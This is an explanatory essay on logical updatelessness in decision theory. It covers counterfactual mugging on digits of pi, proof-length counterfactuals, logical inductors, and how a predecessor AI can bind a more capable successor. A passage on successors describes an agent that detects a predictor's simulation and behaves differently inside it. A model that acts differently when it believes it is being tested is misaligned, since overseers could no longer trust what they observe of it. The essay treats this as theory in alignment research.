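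But this also makes the agent's commitments depend on arbitrary timing. If the paperclip agent first gets access to its own code after it has computed the digit, it has no reason to bind itself to the swap. The staples agent will then get nothing, however early it made its own commitment. A commenter on Slepnev's post noticed that two updateless agents might fail to cooperate just because of when each fixed its preferences, and suggested using such cases to look for a less arbitrary rule.

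### Nesov's reply

One commenter on Slepnev's post saw no reason to treat mathematical facts differently from events. He imagined a fact about the world locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. He suggested that not knowing what is in the safe feels just like not knowing the answer.

Nesov disagreed. He distinguished uncertainty about which worlds are possible, or what they are like, from *indexical* uncertainty, or uncertainty about where you are among them. Opening a box normally resolves indexical uncertainty, because the box is full in some possible worlds and empty in others, and you find out which kind you are in. But if you work out a digit of pi, you know what every working calculator will show for that digit in every possible world.

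Nesov's point matters because a UDT agent compares policies across a fixed collection of possible worlds and uses its observations only to locate itself among them. When a coin lands tails, the heads world stays in the collection with the same weight, and the agent pays because of what it would gain there. But when the agent learns that a digit is even, the worlds with an odd digit drop out of the collection, and paying costs $100 in every world that remains.

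Nesov recognised that the agent could foresee at the outset how each thing it might learn would change its valuation of the policy, and he did not know how it should weigh these different valuations. But for this puzzle, he wrote, the answer "seems to be 'don't pay up'".

His distinction explains why P would have no reason to pay after doing the calculation. It is less persuasive when applied to the AI writing P, which cannot yet tell which worlds will drop out and so has to keep both kinds in its collection. To avoid writing a P that pays, the AI would have to ignore odds at which it would bet, or leave the decision to P. Nesov seemed to favour leaving the decision for later when he discussed Dai's problem, where he asked what one could gain by settling it now if one could work it out later. In Slepnev's version the gain is $4,950, because an AI that leaves the decision to an ordinary updateful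 P gets nothing whatever the digit is.

Nesov himself found this somewhat persuasive. He worked out that if the paperclip and staples agents both know the digit, neither can ever get the larger prize, so learning the digit makes the game worse for them whatever it turns out to be. He thought this could not be right, and wrote that he no longer knew the correct decision or how to think about such decisions. Dai replied that he was in a similar state. Nesov then decided that an agent who knows it has won should keep the universe after all, but retracted this in an edit to the same comment.

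## Whether the logical-coin problem is well defined

Nesov doubted that P should pay. Another objection is that when the digit is odd, nobody can say what P would have done had it been even. Omega gives P $10,000 for an odd digit only if P would have paid for an even one. With an ordinary coin, Omega can work this out by considering what the same program would do if told the coin had landed the other way. But P computes the digit for itself, and if the digit is odd, every correct calculation gives "odd". In the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, jacobt argued that there is therefore no answer to what P would do after verifying that this odd digit is even.

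The difficulty arises only because P checks the digit itself. If P trusted Omega's report, Omega could tell P that the digit was even and observe what P did. jacobt considered asking instead what P would do if its checking routine malfunctioned and returned "even", but then P has to doubt its own faculties.

Scott Garrabrant accepts that doubt in an argument that Demski recounts from memory in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. If Omega finds out what you would do by simulating you, it can tamper with the simulated calculation. So when you compute the digit and get "even", you may be the real agent, who would rather keep the $100, or the simulated one, whose willingness to pay earns the real agent $10,000. Garrabrant's answer is to follow the policy you would have endorsed in advance, which is to pay. What you would have done is now well defined, because Omega runs the simulation and observes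 the result. But your uncertainty is no longer only about mathematics, since you also don't know whether someone has interfered with your reasoning. Demski wondered how far the case for paying depends on the details of Omega's computation.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses the general problem of judging *counterpossibles*, which are claims about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so once the digit is known to be odd, "if it were even, P would pay" and "if it were even, P would refuse" are both provable. Yet some counterpossibles seem better than others. For example, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, much of the internet's cryptography would fail. This claim would still seem right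 after someone had proved that some of those problems are hard to solve. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that a satisfactory general method for judging such claims exists.

### Separating the calculation from the payment

One commenter saw no great difficulty, because P can consist of two routines. The first works out the digit, and the second takes the result and decides whether to pay. Omega can check that the first routine is correct and then examine the second on the input "even". The second routine has a definite output for that input, even if the first never returns "even".

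This works well for a program that pays whenever Omega asks, but less well if, for example, P calculates the digit by two methods and refuses to pay when they disagree. If the digit is even, both methods give "even" and P pays. If the digit is odd and Omega changes only the first result to "even", the second method still gives "odd", so P refuses. Omega would then withhold the $10,000 from a program that does pay when the digit is even.

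To avoid this mistake, Omega would have to find everything in P that depends on the digit and change all of it consistently. That may be feasible for a short program with a labelled routine that computes the digit, but it is unclear what Omega should change in a program that reasons freely about mathematics and might test the digit indirectly.

### Letting the shorter proof count

In another proposal from the same discussion, Omega compares two proofs instead of doing this search: the shortest proof that P pays if the digit is even, and the shortest proof that P does not pay if the digit is even. When the digit is odd, both proofs exist, and Omega believes the conclusion with the shorter proof.

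Suppose P pays whenever asked, and that proving this from its code takes 1,000 steps. The same proof shows that P pays if the digit is even. Proving that P does *not* pay if the digit is even requires proving that the digit is odd, which makes the conditional vacuously true. If that takes a billion steps, Omega counts P as a payer. Omega also judges the program with two methods correctly, as long as it is easy to prove that both methods compute the digit, because assuming that the digit is even then determines both results.

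But suppose some trick proves in 100 steps that the digit is odd. Then both conclusions about P have proofs of little more than 100 steps, whatever P's code is, and the 1,000-step proof that P pays no longer matters. A commenter asked why an agent should be penalised for this when it may have no way to make its willingness to pay easier to prove.

Another participant in the discussion noted that adding theorems as axioms also changes the relative lengths of proofs, so agents in different situations would disagree about what would have happened. Omega has already computed the digit. If it could use the result as an axiom, it could prove in a couple of lines both that P would pay and that P would refuse. Omega therefore has to leave the digit out of its axioms when it judges P, and a full statement of the problem must specify what else it leaves out.

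Garrabrant conjectured that the shorter proof leads to the right answer when the difference in length is large. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents an agent with two actions. Action 1 is worth 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they are not, and action 2 is worth 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can find a proof, within some length limit, that doing so would earn it 10.

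Since arithmetic is presumably consistent, action 1 should earn 10. But there is a short proof that it would earn 0, and any proof that it would earn 10 is much longer. The short proof starts from the assumption that the agent takes action 1. It follows that the agent's search for a proof succeeded, and then, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that arithmetic is inconsistent. Each step is valid, but the proof goes backwards from the action to its cause. When we ask what an action would lead to, we usually hold its causes fixed.

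*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* offered a different measure that handled this example, but according to a later note at the top of the post, the new version fails too. These examples show that an Omega relying on proof length would misjudge some agents. They don't show that it would misjudge P, because they involve stranger agents than a program that pays whenever asked.

### Easy and hard coins

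One way to deal with the penalty is to exclude the cases that cause it. A commenter suggested that the outcome of a logical coin is supposed to be harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. We can call a coin *hard* for an agent if any proof of its outcome is much longer than a proof of what the agent would do, and *easy* otherwise. The equation 1 = 1 is easy for every agent. No agent would have committed itself to paying on it, so the commenter saw no clear reason for an updateless agent to pay either.

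The question is also easier to make sense of when the false assumption takes a long proof to refute. According to the revised proposal on proof length, a mathematician could say a good deal about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, presuming that the theorem's proof has to be long. Saying anything is much harder when the assumption leads to a contradiction in a few lines.

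However, a fact with a short proof may still be unknown, because short proofs can be hard to find. Before Bertrand Russell found his paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently about sets from axioms that led quickly to a contradiction. An AI that had overlooked the 100-step trick would give even odds on the digit and would commit P to paying. Restricting the problem to hard coins rules out that bet, although nothing about the AI's own position is unusual. The AI may also be unable to tell whether a coin is hard.

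### When agent and predictor search for proofs

This last difficulty shows up clearly in a model that a commenter built under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a post on the different ways in which ignoring what one has learned can pay off. The agent uses only short proofs. Omega judges the agent by medium proofs, which are long enough to simulate it completely. Proving how the coin falls takes a long proof. The payoffs are as follows:

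| How the coin falls | Condition | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Against the agent | The agent pays | −$100 |
| Against the agent | The agent refuses | $0 |
| For the agent | A medium proof exists that the agent pays if the coin falls against it | $10,000 |
| For the agent | No such proof exists | $0 |

For each action, the agent looks for short proofs of what it would receive under each result. It adds the two amounts, which gives both results equal weight, and takes the action with the highest total it has found.

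If the agent pays, Omega can prove this by simulating the agent. The agent has a short proof of that fact, so it calculates that paying yields $10,000 − $100 = $9,900. Refusing would look better only if the agent could prove that it would receive the $10,000 even if it refused.

If the agent found such a proof and refused to pay, there would be a medium proof that it refuses, and also a medium proof that it pays if the coin falls against it. Together, these would give a medium proof that the coin falls in the agent's favour. That is impossible, because any proof of how the coin falls is long. The agent therefore finds nothing better than $9,900, and it pays.

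The commenter then pointed out a serious flaw. The model stipulates that the coin is hard, but the agent doesn't know this. As far as the agent can tell, a medium proof might show that the coin falls in its favour. If so, "the agent pays if the coin falls against it" would be provable for every agent, because the condition would be provably false, and Omega would reward even agents that refuse. To rule this out, the agent would have to show that medium proofs never lead to a contradiction, which it cannot do with short proofs. So it pays without working out what refusing would be worth.

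This Omega also treats easy coins differently from an Omega that compares proof lengths, though both treat hard coins the same way. If an easy coin falls in the agent's favour, this Omega rewards everyone, while the other has no clear basis for rewarding anyone.

The commenter expected the same trouble for an agent that used probabilities instead of proofs. Someone disagreed, arguing that an agent could guess from experience, or from cryptographers' assumptions, that a particular coin is hard. If the agent had no basis for such a guess, it would be right to allow for the coin being easy. The commenter accepted that this might work.

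A short calculation suggests that the guess need not be a confident one. Let *h* be the agent's probability that the coin is too hard for Omega's medium proofs, and suppose that the agent gives even odds on the result in either case:

Pay: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse: 0.5 × (1 − *h*) × $10,000 = $5,000 × (1 − *h*)

Paying is better whenever *h* is above 1%, so an agent that can even roughly estimate the probability that the coin is hard can usually decide whether to pay.

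### Weighting proofs at the 2013 workshop

To calculate with probabilities, an agent needs a logical prior that still makes sense when one of the possibilities is contradictory. Slepnev worked on finding such a prior with Paul Christiano and others at a MIRI workshop in September 2013. His *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describe two failed attempts and one that seemed to succeed.

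They first tried building theories by adding axioms at random, checking only that no short proof led to a contradiction. Sometimes adding either a statement or its negation would create a short contradiction, so the construction could not continue. Next they tried scoring theories by how many consistency requirements each theory met. A supposition would then imply whatever held in the highest-scoring theory that contained it. By this standard, the axioms of arithmetic implied both that arithmetic is consistent and that it isn't.

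The third attempt also uses proof length, but as a matter of degree. It generates proofs at random, with a probability that depends on their length, and discards the invalid ones. Among the valid proofs that start from "the agent does *a*" and end with a payoff, the share that end with a particular payoff is that payoff's probability. For example, if each extra step halved a proof's chance of being generated, a payoff whose only proof was ten steps shorter than another payoff's only proof would be 1,024 times as probable.

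The agent can also apply the method to a theory that contains a false statement, such as ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even". It does the calculation in one theory where the digit is even and another where it is odd, weights the results by its prior, and chooses the program that does best on average. Slepnev called this algorithm UDT1.5. Because the agent chooses a program rather than an immediate action, it can calculate the digit before a straight bet and still pay in the mugging.

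Slepnev claimed this result only for "a suitable prior", and Demski later wrote that the workshop's prior did not seem to have the properties he wanted. *Counterfactual Induction* presents another attempt, which combines counterfactuals based on proof length with a variant of the logical inductor. The resulting values are not ordinary probabilities. If exactly one of four events must happen, each could have a value of about one half, for a total of 2 instead of 1. An agent cannot weight its payoffs by these values in the usual way.

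### How Omega chose the question

Even if everyone agrees on how Omega judges P, Omega may still have picked a digit that it knew would go against the agent. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that Omega could avoid this problem by tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on "odd" or "even". Even if Omega knew the digit, it would lose half the time. Someone then asked about an Omega that rewards you if the ten-billionth digit is 0, 2 or 5, and that chose those numbers because people have ten fingers. The commenter answered that if this was the only reason and could be verified, the event should count as random with probability 0.3.

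In both cases the agent can be sure that Omega did not choose the question because of its answer, so nobody can use the game to pump money out of the agent. But this safeguard, like choosing a digit at a random position, makes the logical coin much more like an ordinary one.

The discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness* tests this with an obviously false statement. Omega says it would have given you $100 if the second prime were 4, but only if you would give it $1 when the statement is false. One participant at first thought you should work out how Omega came to choose this statement and ignore your own uncertainty about primes. The reply was that some of these bets are bad, and that you shouldn't give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world you always thought incredibly unlikely just because Omega thought otherwise.

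The participant came to agree that you probably shouldn't pay in the second-prime case, but still thought that Omega's procedure mattered. If Omega searches for complicated false statements and promises a reward if they are true, you should refuse to pay, even if you had no idea beforehand whether they were true. A further reply considered an Omega whose procedure is as likely to select true sentences as false ones. Paying might then be part of a policy that does well on average, even when the sentence turns out to have the form "A and not A".

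The *q* in the earlier calculation should therefore be the probability that a fact chosen by Omega's method favours the agent. If Omega looks for falsehoods, *q* is zero no matter how little the AI knows about the statement.

### What the author of P needs to know

After going through these difficulties, someone in the 2012 discussion remarked that formulating the problem had begun to look about as hard as solving it. The AI that writes P has an easier task, because it is betting on a digit. It needs to know only which programs will win the $10,000, and for that it does not need a general theory of what would be true if mathematics were different. Suppose Omega announces that it will run P's payment rule on the input "even", or that it will compare proof lengths. A program that pays whenever asked qualifies under either rule, provided the digit is hard to determine. The AI can improve its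 chances by keeping the payment rule simple, so that a proof that P pays is short.

The AI needs to know Omega's rule, or at least to have probabilities over the possible rules. If Omega rewards every program when the digit is easy, binding P is worth less. If nothing determines which programs Omega rewards, the AI can't calculate an expected payoff, which the argument for binding P requires.

An AI preparing its successor for games that it cannot foresee has a harder task because no one will have announced the rules. Dai's paperclip and staples agents face this difficulty. Dai maintained that his problem is well defined anyway. In his view, how the staples agent would judge you in the impossible world where it has control is part of the solution, so nobody has to stipulate it. But the agents then have to do what Omega did in the other version. Before you hand over a universe, you need a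 way to tell whether the staples agent would have handed one to you if the digit had been even, and it needs a way to tell the same about you.

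## Why a successor that knows more mathematics is harder to bind

An AI that writes a successor for games it cannot foresee also cannot anticipate some of the theorems the successor will prove. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) argues that this is why updatelessness is easy with coin flips but hard with mathematics.

### A complete table of responses

Garrabrant starts from the simple models in which researchers know how to define updatelessness. The agent in these models is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every mathematical truth from the start and learns only how events turn out. It never becomes more capable than it is at the beginning, so it can work out in advance the best response to every series of observations it might make and list the responses in a table. Later agents only have to look up their situation and carry out the response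 listed. Garrabrant remarks that we might as well regard the first agent as the only one, since the others can follow its policy without thinking.

Under logical uncertainty, the later agents are smarter than the first because they have proved more theorems as well as seen more events. The first agent is too small to hold a policy that covers everything they might prove, so it chooses a complicated program and lets it run. An agent that is updateless about mathematics therefore has to hand control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand, whereas one that is updateless about coins hands control to a simple policy that it understands.

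A successor that knows more mathematics is harder to bind partly because the first agent has to plan for more possible answers. Suppose the successor will settle twenty yes-or-no mathematical questions, and the first agent wants to specify a response to every combination of answers. The table needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, and ten more questions would take it past a billion. Comparing tables is even harder than storing one, because if each row calls for a yes or a no, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible tables, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same problem in general terms. An updateful agent searches for a good action, while an updateless agent searches for a good reaction to every possible observation, and under UDT the earlier and smaller self has to do this much larger search.

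A short rule can fill a long table of responses, so the table's size alone need not be a problem. For example, "Pay whenever Omega asks" covers all million rows of a counterfactual mugging. But the first agent has no way to know which response is right for a given row.

In chess, the rules settle everything except what the opponent will do. A novice can list positions in a table but cannot write the best reply next to each one. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making the same moves. A programmer who could fill in the table would therefore not need the program. An omniscient agent can fill it in because it knows everything that follows from the rules, but for a limited agent, filling in a row may mean doing the mathematics that it built the successor to do.

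Mathematical rows also differ from rows of coin tosses. Any of the 1,048,576 sequences of twenty tosses might come up, but only one row of answers to twenty mathematical questions is possible, because every other row contains a falsehood. The first agent cannot tell which row is correct, so it has to choose responses for all of them.

### The same digit in two games

Could the first agent avoid all this by keeping its successor ignorant? Suppose the successor will play two games that depend on the millionth digit of pi. In one, a stranger offers an even-money bet of $100 on whether the digit is odd or even, and the successor may choose its side. The other is Omega's counterfactual mugging with the usual stakes. The first agent cannot compute the digit and thinks odd and even equally likely, so it values three possible successors as follows:

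| Successor | Bet | Mugging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never computes the digit, and pays Omega | $0 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Computes the digit and uses it in both games | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Computes the digit, uses it in the bet, and pays Omega anyway | $100 | $4,950 | $5,050 |

As in Slepnev's comparison of the two games, the first agent wants a successor that does the calculation for the bet but still pays Omega. Keeping the successor ignorant costs only $100 here, but if the stranger's bet were for more than $4,950, the first agent would prefer a successor that refuses Omega to one that never does the calculation. The first agent therefore has to control how the successor uses what it learns, rather than forbid it to learn.

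Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, writes that an agent that expects a mugging that depends on the trillionth digit of pi has a reason not to learn the digit, but also many reasons to learn it, since it may be useful elsewhere. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant unless someone is punishing it for what it knows, because it learns by reacting to news in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said the choice he had in mind was whether to let a particular action depend on a particular piece of information. More dependence helps an agent respond well in some situations but lets others exploit it in different ones, and he knows of no rule for telling these apart that doesn't rely on the agent's earlier beliefs.

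An agent that knew which games it would face could write instructions for each one in advance. In Soto's example, an agent that expects the digit to be useful only in a TV quiz can commit itself to computing it there, answering the question and then forgetting it. An agent that expects exactly one mugging can commit itself to paying and use the digit everywhere else. But agents usually don't know which situations they will face or which information will help.

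Soto thinks that if the successor learns everything first and then decides which information to use, the same problem arises in that decision. If the decision depends on everything the successor has learned, the digit can affect it, and a successor that knows the digit is even will decide to use that fact and keep its $100. If the decision doesn't depend on what the successor has learned, the first agent might as well have made it.

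### Facts that should change the answer

The first agent wants P to pay whatever the digit turns out to be. It does not follow that P should pay whatever else it learns. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a post that grew out of a discussion with Demski, illustrates this with two random bits. Suppose the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second bit matches it 75% of the time. Omega asks for $1 if the second bit is 0. If the second bit is 1, Omega gives $2 to an agent that would have paid. An agent that always pays can expect

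0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

Now let the agent look at the first bit before it chooses a policy:

First bit is 1: paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25

First bit is 0: paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25

The agent should pay only if the first bit is 1. This policy is worth half of $1.25, or about 63 cents, so looking at the first bit is worth about 13 cents. The calculation assumes that Omega keeps the first bit fixed when working out what the agent would have done if the second bit had been different. *Doubts about Updatelessness* generalises the result by showing that an agent does best to choose a policy only after learning everything that Omega's counterfactual leaves unchanged. The proof uses ordinary probabilities and, according to the post, doesn't quite carry over to a logical inductor.

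If something similar does hold for mathematics, the first agent's instructions become much harder to write. Suppose the successor proves that 999 in every 1,000 digits in certain positions are even, and the millionth digit is in one of those positions. If Omega would keep this theorem in its what-if, the first agent would want the successor to refuse to pay, because paying is a bad bet at those odds. If Omega would discard the theorem along with the true digit, the first agent would want the successor to pay. The successor therefore has to sort its discoveries by how Omega would treat them. The first agent can't do this in advance because it doesn't know what the successor will discover.

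A more capable successor may also find an option that the first agent overlooked. The same post considers an agent that knows the digit and can tell when Omega is simulating it with a false one. This agent would pay only inside the simulation. In Slepnev's game it would collect $10,000 if the digit was odd and lose nothing if it was even, so it would be worth $5,000 to the first agent instead of $4,950. But if it failed to notice the false digit, it would refuse to pay inside the simulation and get nothing. This strategy is worth trying only if it works more than 99% of the time, and the first agent may be unable to judge whether it would.

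### Situations nobody foresaw

In all these cases the first agent could at least describe the game. Demski and Garrabrant write that UDT "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations". Standard probability theory meets this condition because the prior contains every possibility from the start, and learning only rules some out. A real agent is smaller than the world it lives in and has to think of new possibilities over time, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all the later self's decisions.

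An agent can mechanically list every statement of arithmetic without knowing why a given one might matter, so the ability to list them doesn't make mathematics safer in this respect. For example, a mathematician in 1700 could have written down a claim about how hard it is to factor large numbers, but she had no reason to plan for a world in which bank security depended on it.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) works through a case based on the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Alice loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves, and nothing if only the other driver swerves. The other driver can predict her perfectly and will swerve if she will keep going whatever happens. Alice therefore commits to keep going and expects to lose nothing.

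Then the other driver keeps going too. It now occurs to Alice that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict. Her commitment took no account of such drivers because she had not thought of them, which is different from having thought of them and given them a low probability.

Macé and colleagues call Alice *closed-minded* if she keeps to her plan regardless. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability *c* she should have given to such drivers at the outset, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that is best by this corrected prior. Her original plan, to keep going, has an expected loss of 10*c*, and swerving has a loss of 1, so she should swerve if *c* is above 10%. If *c* is 50%, her original plan has an expected loss of 5.

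Being open-minded can also leave Alice open to exploitation. An ordinary predictor who foresees this can keep going just to make her think of a reckless driver. She will then swerve and lose 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that no version of updatelessness can both always follow the best policy according to the corrected prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer to follow the corrected prior and accept that others will sometimes exploit this.

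In a reply to a comment on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé and colleagues describe this as a form of deference: the early agent recognises that it is not aware of everything and defers to its later self. In ordinary updatelessness, the later self defers to the earlier one. An agent that wants both kinds of deference needs to say what counts as a new possibility, or its successor could easily escape its commitments. Suppose the successor proves that the digit is even and calls this something the first agent had not considered. The first agent had considered that the digit might be even, so the proof should not release the successor from paying. But the first agent may never have thought of the theorem the proof relies on, and it is less clear what the successor should do then. Macé and colleagues leave unawareness of logical possibilities for future work.

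### One centre of control

Garrabrant claims that an agent can be reflectively stable only if a single centre of control stays the same throughout its life. This centre must be simple enough for the agent to follow early on, and the agent must keep following it after becoming a powerful optimiser.

For an AI that rewrites itself at noon, the centre might be the rule "choose the policy that is best by the probabilities held at noon". The early agent can apply this rule roughly, and the late agent can consider many more policies. But the late agent has to do mathematics to work out what a policy would earn, and that mathematics may reveal the digit. If it uses the digit, it will find that paying loses $100, just as an updateful agent would. If it uses no new mathematics, it will be no better at judging policies than the early agent was. Any procedure for selecting the successor's policy therefore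 has to allow some new mathematics but not all of it.

Garrabrant does not prove that a single centre is necessary. His argument is most convincing for games in which someone responds to the agent's policy. In other games, an agent can keep its goals and update on every theorem it proves without giving its earlier self reason to object.

Garrabrant also compares the first agent to a person who directs a more capable AI. She is in control at first because she designs the AI, but she may find it hard to stay in control. He calls this kind of problem *robust delegation*. It includes *corrigibility* (how to build an AI that lets people correct it) and *value learning* (how an AI can learn what people want).

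The comparison is imperfect. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why delegation is hard. People may be unable to write down exactly what they want, and a delegate is useful only if it can act independently, even in situations that the person who appointed it could not understand. The AI in Slepnev's game does not have the first problem, because it wants dollars and can specify that goal precisely.

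But the predecessor also wants its successor to give weight to a world in which the digit is odd, and the successor may have proved that no such world is possible. Demski and Garrabrant compare the more capable party to someone trying to help a toddler, whose goals may depend on ideas about the world that make no sense. An adult would usually correct the toddler's mistake and then help. A logically updateless successor must sometimes leave its predecessor's mistake uncorrected, because the predecessor bound it to do so. How well this works depends on how good the predecessor's beliefs were.

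### What the weaker agent can check

An agent can trust its future self without predicting it in detail. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to visiting a new city, where people may plan their route but not their individual steps. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know what moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they understood how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win.

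By assumption, the AI that writes P cannot do P's calculations before Omega arrives, so it cannot predict P's output by working through them. A commenter on *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could, in theory, predict Deep Blue's every move by doing its calculations on paper, but this is true only if the person has enough time.

This AI can prove general statements about P. It can't prove that P will find an even digit and then pay, but it may be able to prove that P will pay if asked, *whatever* result P's calculation gives. That proof requires no knowledge of pi if P has a separate payment rule, but the AI may find no proof at all if P reasons freely about whether to pay. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski similarly says that good policies should ideally have structure that makes them legible, so that the agent isn't choosing programs blindly.

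Testing a successor is a poor substitute for understanding its code, because a successor that pays in every trial may still refuse the first time the money is real. Demski and Garrabrant imagine looking for a program that always outputs 1, when some programs output 1 for a very long time and then output 0. To be sure of a program by observation alone, you would have to watch it for longer than any program of the same length can run before its first 0. This waiting time grows faster than any computable function of the program's length.

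Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is good. The first agent would like to reason that whatever the successor proves is true, so its actions will be good. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" only for statements *S* that it can already prove. The first agent therefore cannot establish in general that its own proof system is trustworthy, and a successor with a stronger system is even harder to vouch for. Demski and Garrabrant call this the *Löbian obstacle*. The workarounds they knew of covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any plan that is good enough.

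Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a related result about AI systems that modify themselves. No check guaranteed to finish can approve every program that is an improvement and reject every program that isn't. A check that only judges a program's performance over a limited time can be perfectly accurate, but a series of changes it approves may each raise the measured score while true performance gets worse.

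The first agent can still bind its successor, because it can limit itself to designs that are simple enough to verify instead of judging every possible program. It will then miss better successors whose merits it cannot prove. In Slepnev's game this costs it at most $50, the difference between a P that always pays and one that can reliably spot Omega's false digit. For a successor meant to discover new mathematics and act on it, the restriction may remove most of what made it worth building.

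## Choosing a policy early and using later mathematics

A first agent doesn't need to understand all the mathematics its successor will do. It can write a short rule for using mathematical results and leave a long calculation to find them. For example, the rule could be "Pay Omega whatever the digit is, and bet on whichever parity the calculation finds." Demski turned this idea into a general procedure in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The procedure uses a logical inductor to assign probabilities to mathematical statements at an early and a late stage of calculation.

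### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each mathematical statement as a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A logical inductor posts prices every day and has to buy or sell at those prices. If it prices "the millionth digit of pi is odd" at 50 cents, it gives that statement a probability of 50%.

Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. On day *n* it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters. Traders are computer programs that see the history of prices and place orders with the inductor. Each trader may spend longer on its orders each day, but its running time can grow only as fast as some fixed power of *n*.

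Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 on shares worth $10, and it makes another 50 cents every day after that. It has risked no more than $5, and its winnings can grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader *exploits* the market. A logical inductor is a market that no trader of this kind can exploit.

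Many other good properties follow from this requirement, including even odds on the parity of remote digits of pi that no trader can predict. If the price of "odd" stayed at 60 cents, a trader could sell a share on every digit and make an average of 10 cents per share. Once the theorem process determines a digit, the price of "odd" for that digit moves towards $1 or zero.

If a fast program keeps producing statements that turn out to be provable, an inductor learns to price new ones near $1 long before their proofs appear. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

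The algorithm for building an inductor combines the traders into one big trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the big trader neither buys nor sells. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change smoothly with the price, so between a price at which it buys and a price at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither.

All these guarantees concern the long run. An inductor could assign nonsensical probabilities for its first thousand days and still meet the definition, since traders could make only a limited profit from those days. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and point out that it does not make decisions.

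### Acting on the latest prices

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a game in which an agent does badly if it uses an inductor in the obvious way, running it for as long as possible and then taking the action that looks best by the latest prices. The agent can take 5 or 10. It knows a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0.

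Let the reward be 100. An agent that takes the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 can expect

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (10 + 100) = 57.5

But an agent that sees a 0 has no chance of the reward, so it takes the 10. An agent that sees a 1 can no longer affect what it would have done on seeing a 0, so it also takes the 10. The agent gets 10 either way, but before learning the bit, it would have wanted to commit to taking the 5 on a 0, so it isn't reflectively stable.

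An updateless agent with ordinary probabilities would solve this by going back to its prior. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point, because its first-day prices may be worthless and its later prices do not come from combining them with evidence. To go back, an agent that uses a logical inductor must pick some later day.

### A short run and a long run

Demski's procedure picks that day in advance. Let *n* be the number of days for which the agent can run its inductor before it has to act, and let *f*(*n*) be a much smaller number, such as the logarithm of *n*. The agent then does the following:

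1. It runs the inductor for *f*(*n*) days.
2. It uses the prices on that day to estimate what it would earn by adopting each policy on a list.
3. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor on to day *n*.
5. It gives the day-*n* prices to the policy and takes the action that the policy returns.

If P*ₙ* stands for the prices on day *n*, U for the payoff and E for an expected value calculated from the prices on day *f*(*n*), then

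chosen policy = the *p* with the highest E(U | policy = *p*)

action = chosen policy(P*ₙ*)

A policy here is a program that takes the whole set of late prices as input. If logarithms are taken to base 2, an agent with a million days would choose its policy on day 20.

Demski adds two safeguards. The agent adopts a policy at random on rare occasions that the early market cannot predict. Otherwise it might wrongly price some policy as terrible and never discover the mistake because it never tries the policy. The list of policies must also grow slowly. An agent that picks the highest of many rough estimates will tend to pick one that is too high. If it compares a thousand worthless policies and each estimate may be off by up to $50, the winner will probably look worth nearly $50. A trader can profit by betting against the top-rated policies until the error disappears, but only if the list grows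 slowly enough for the trader to keep up.

Suppose the agent faces both Omega's mugging and a stranger's even-money bet of $100 on the millionth digit of pi. Assume, generously, that 20 days are enough to produce sensible prices but far too few to compute the digit. On day 20 the price of "odd" is 50 cents, so the agent values paying Omega at $4,950 and refusing at $0.

For the bet, always choosing "odd" or always choosing "even" is worth nothing on average. A third policy is to bet on whichever parity has the higher price on day 1,000,000. The agent doesn't yet know which that will be, but logical inductors learn to trust their later prices more than their current ones. If the early market gives the late price a 90% chance of pointing to the right parity, this policy is worth

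0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $80

If the late price is sure to be right, the policy is worth the full $100. Either way, the agent adopts the rule "pay Omega, and bet on the parity with the higher late price".

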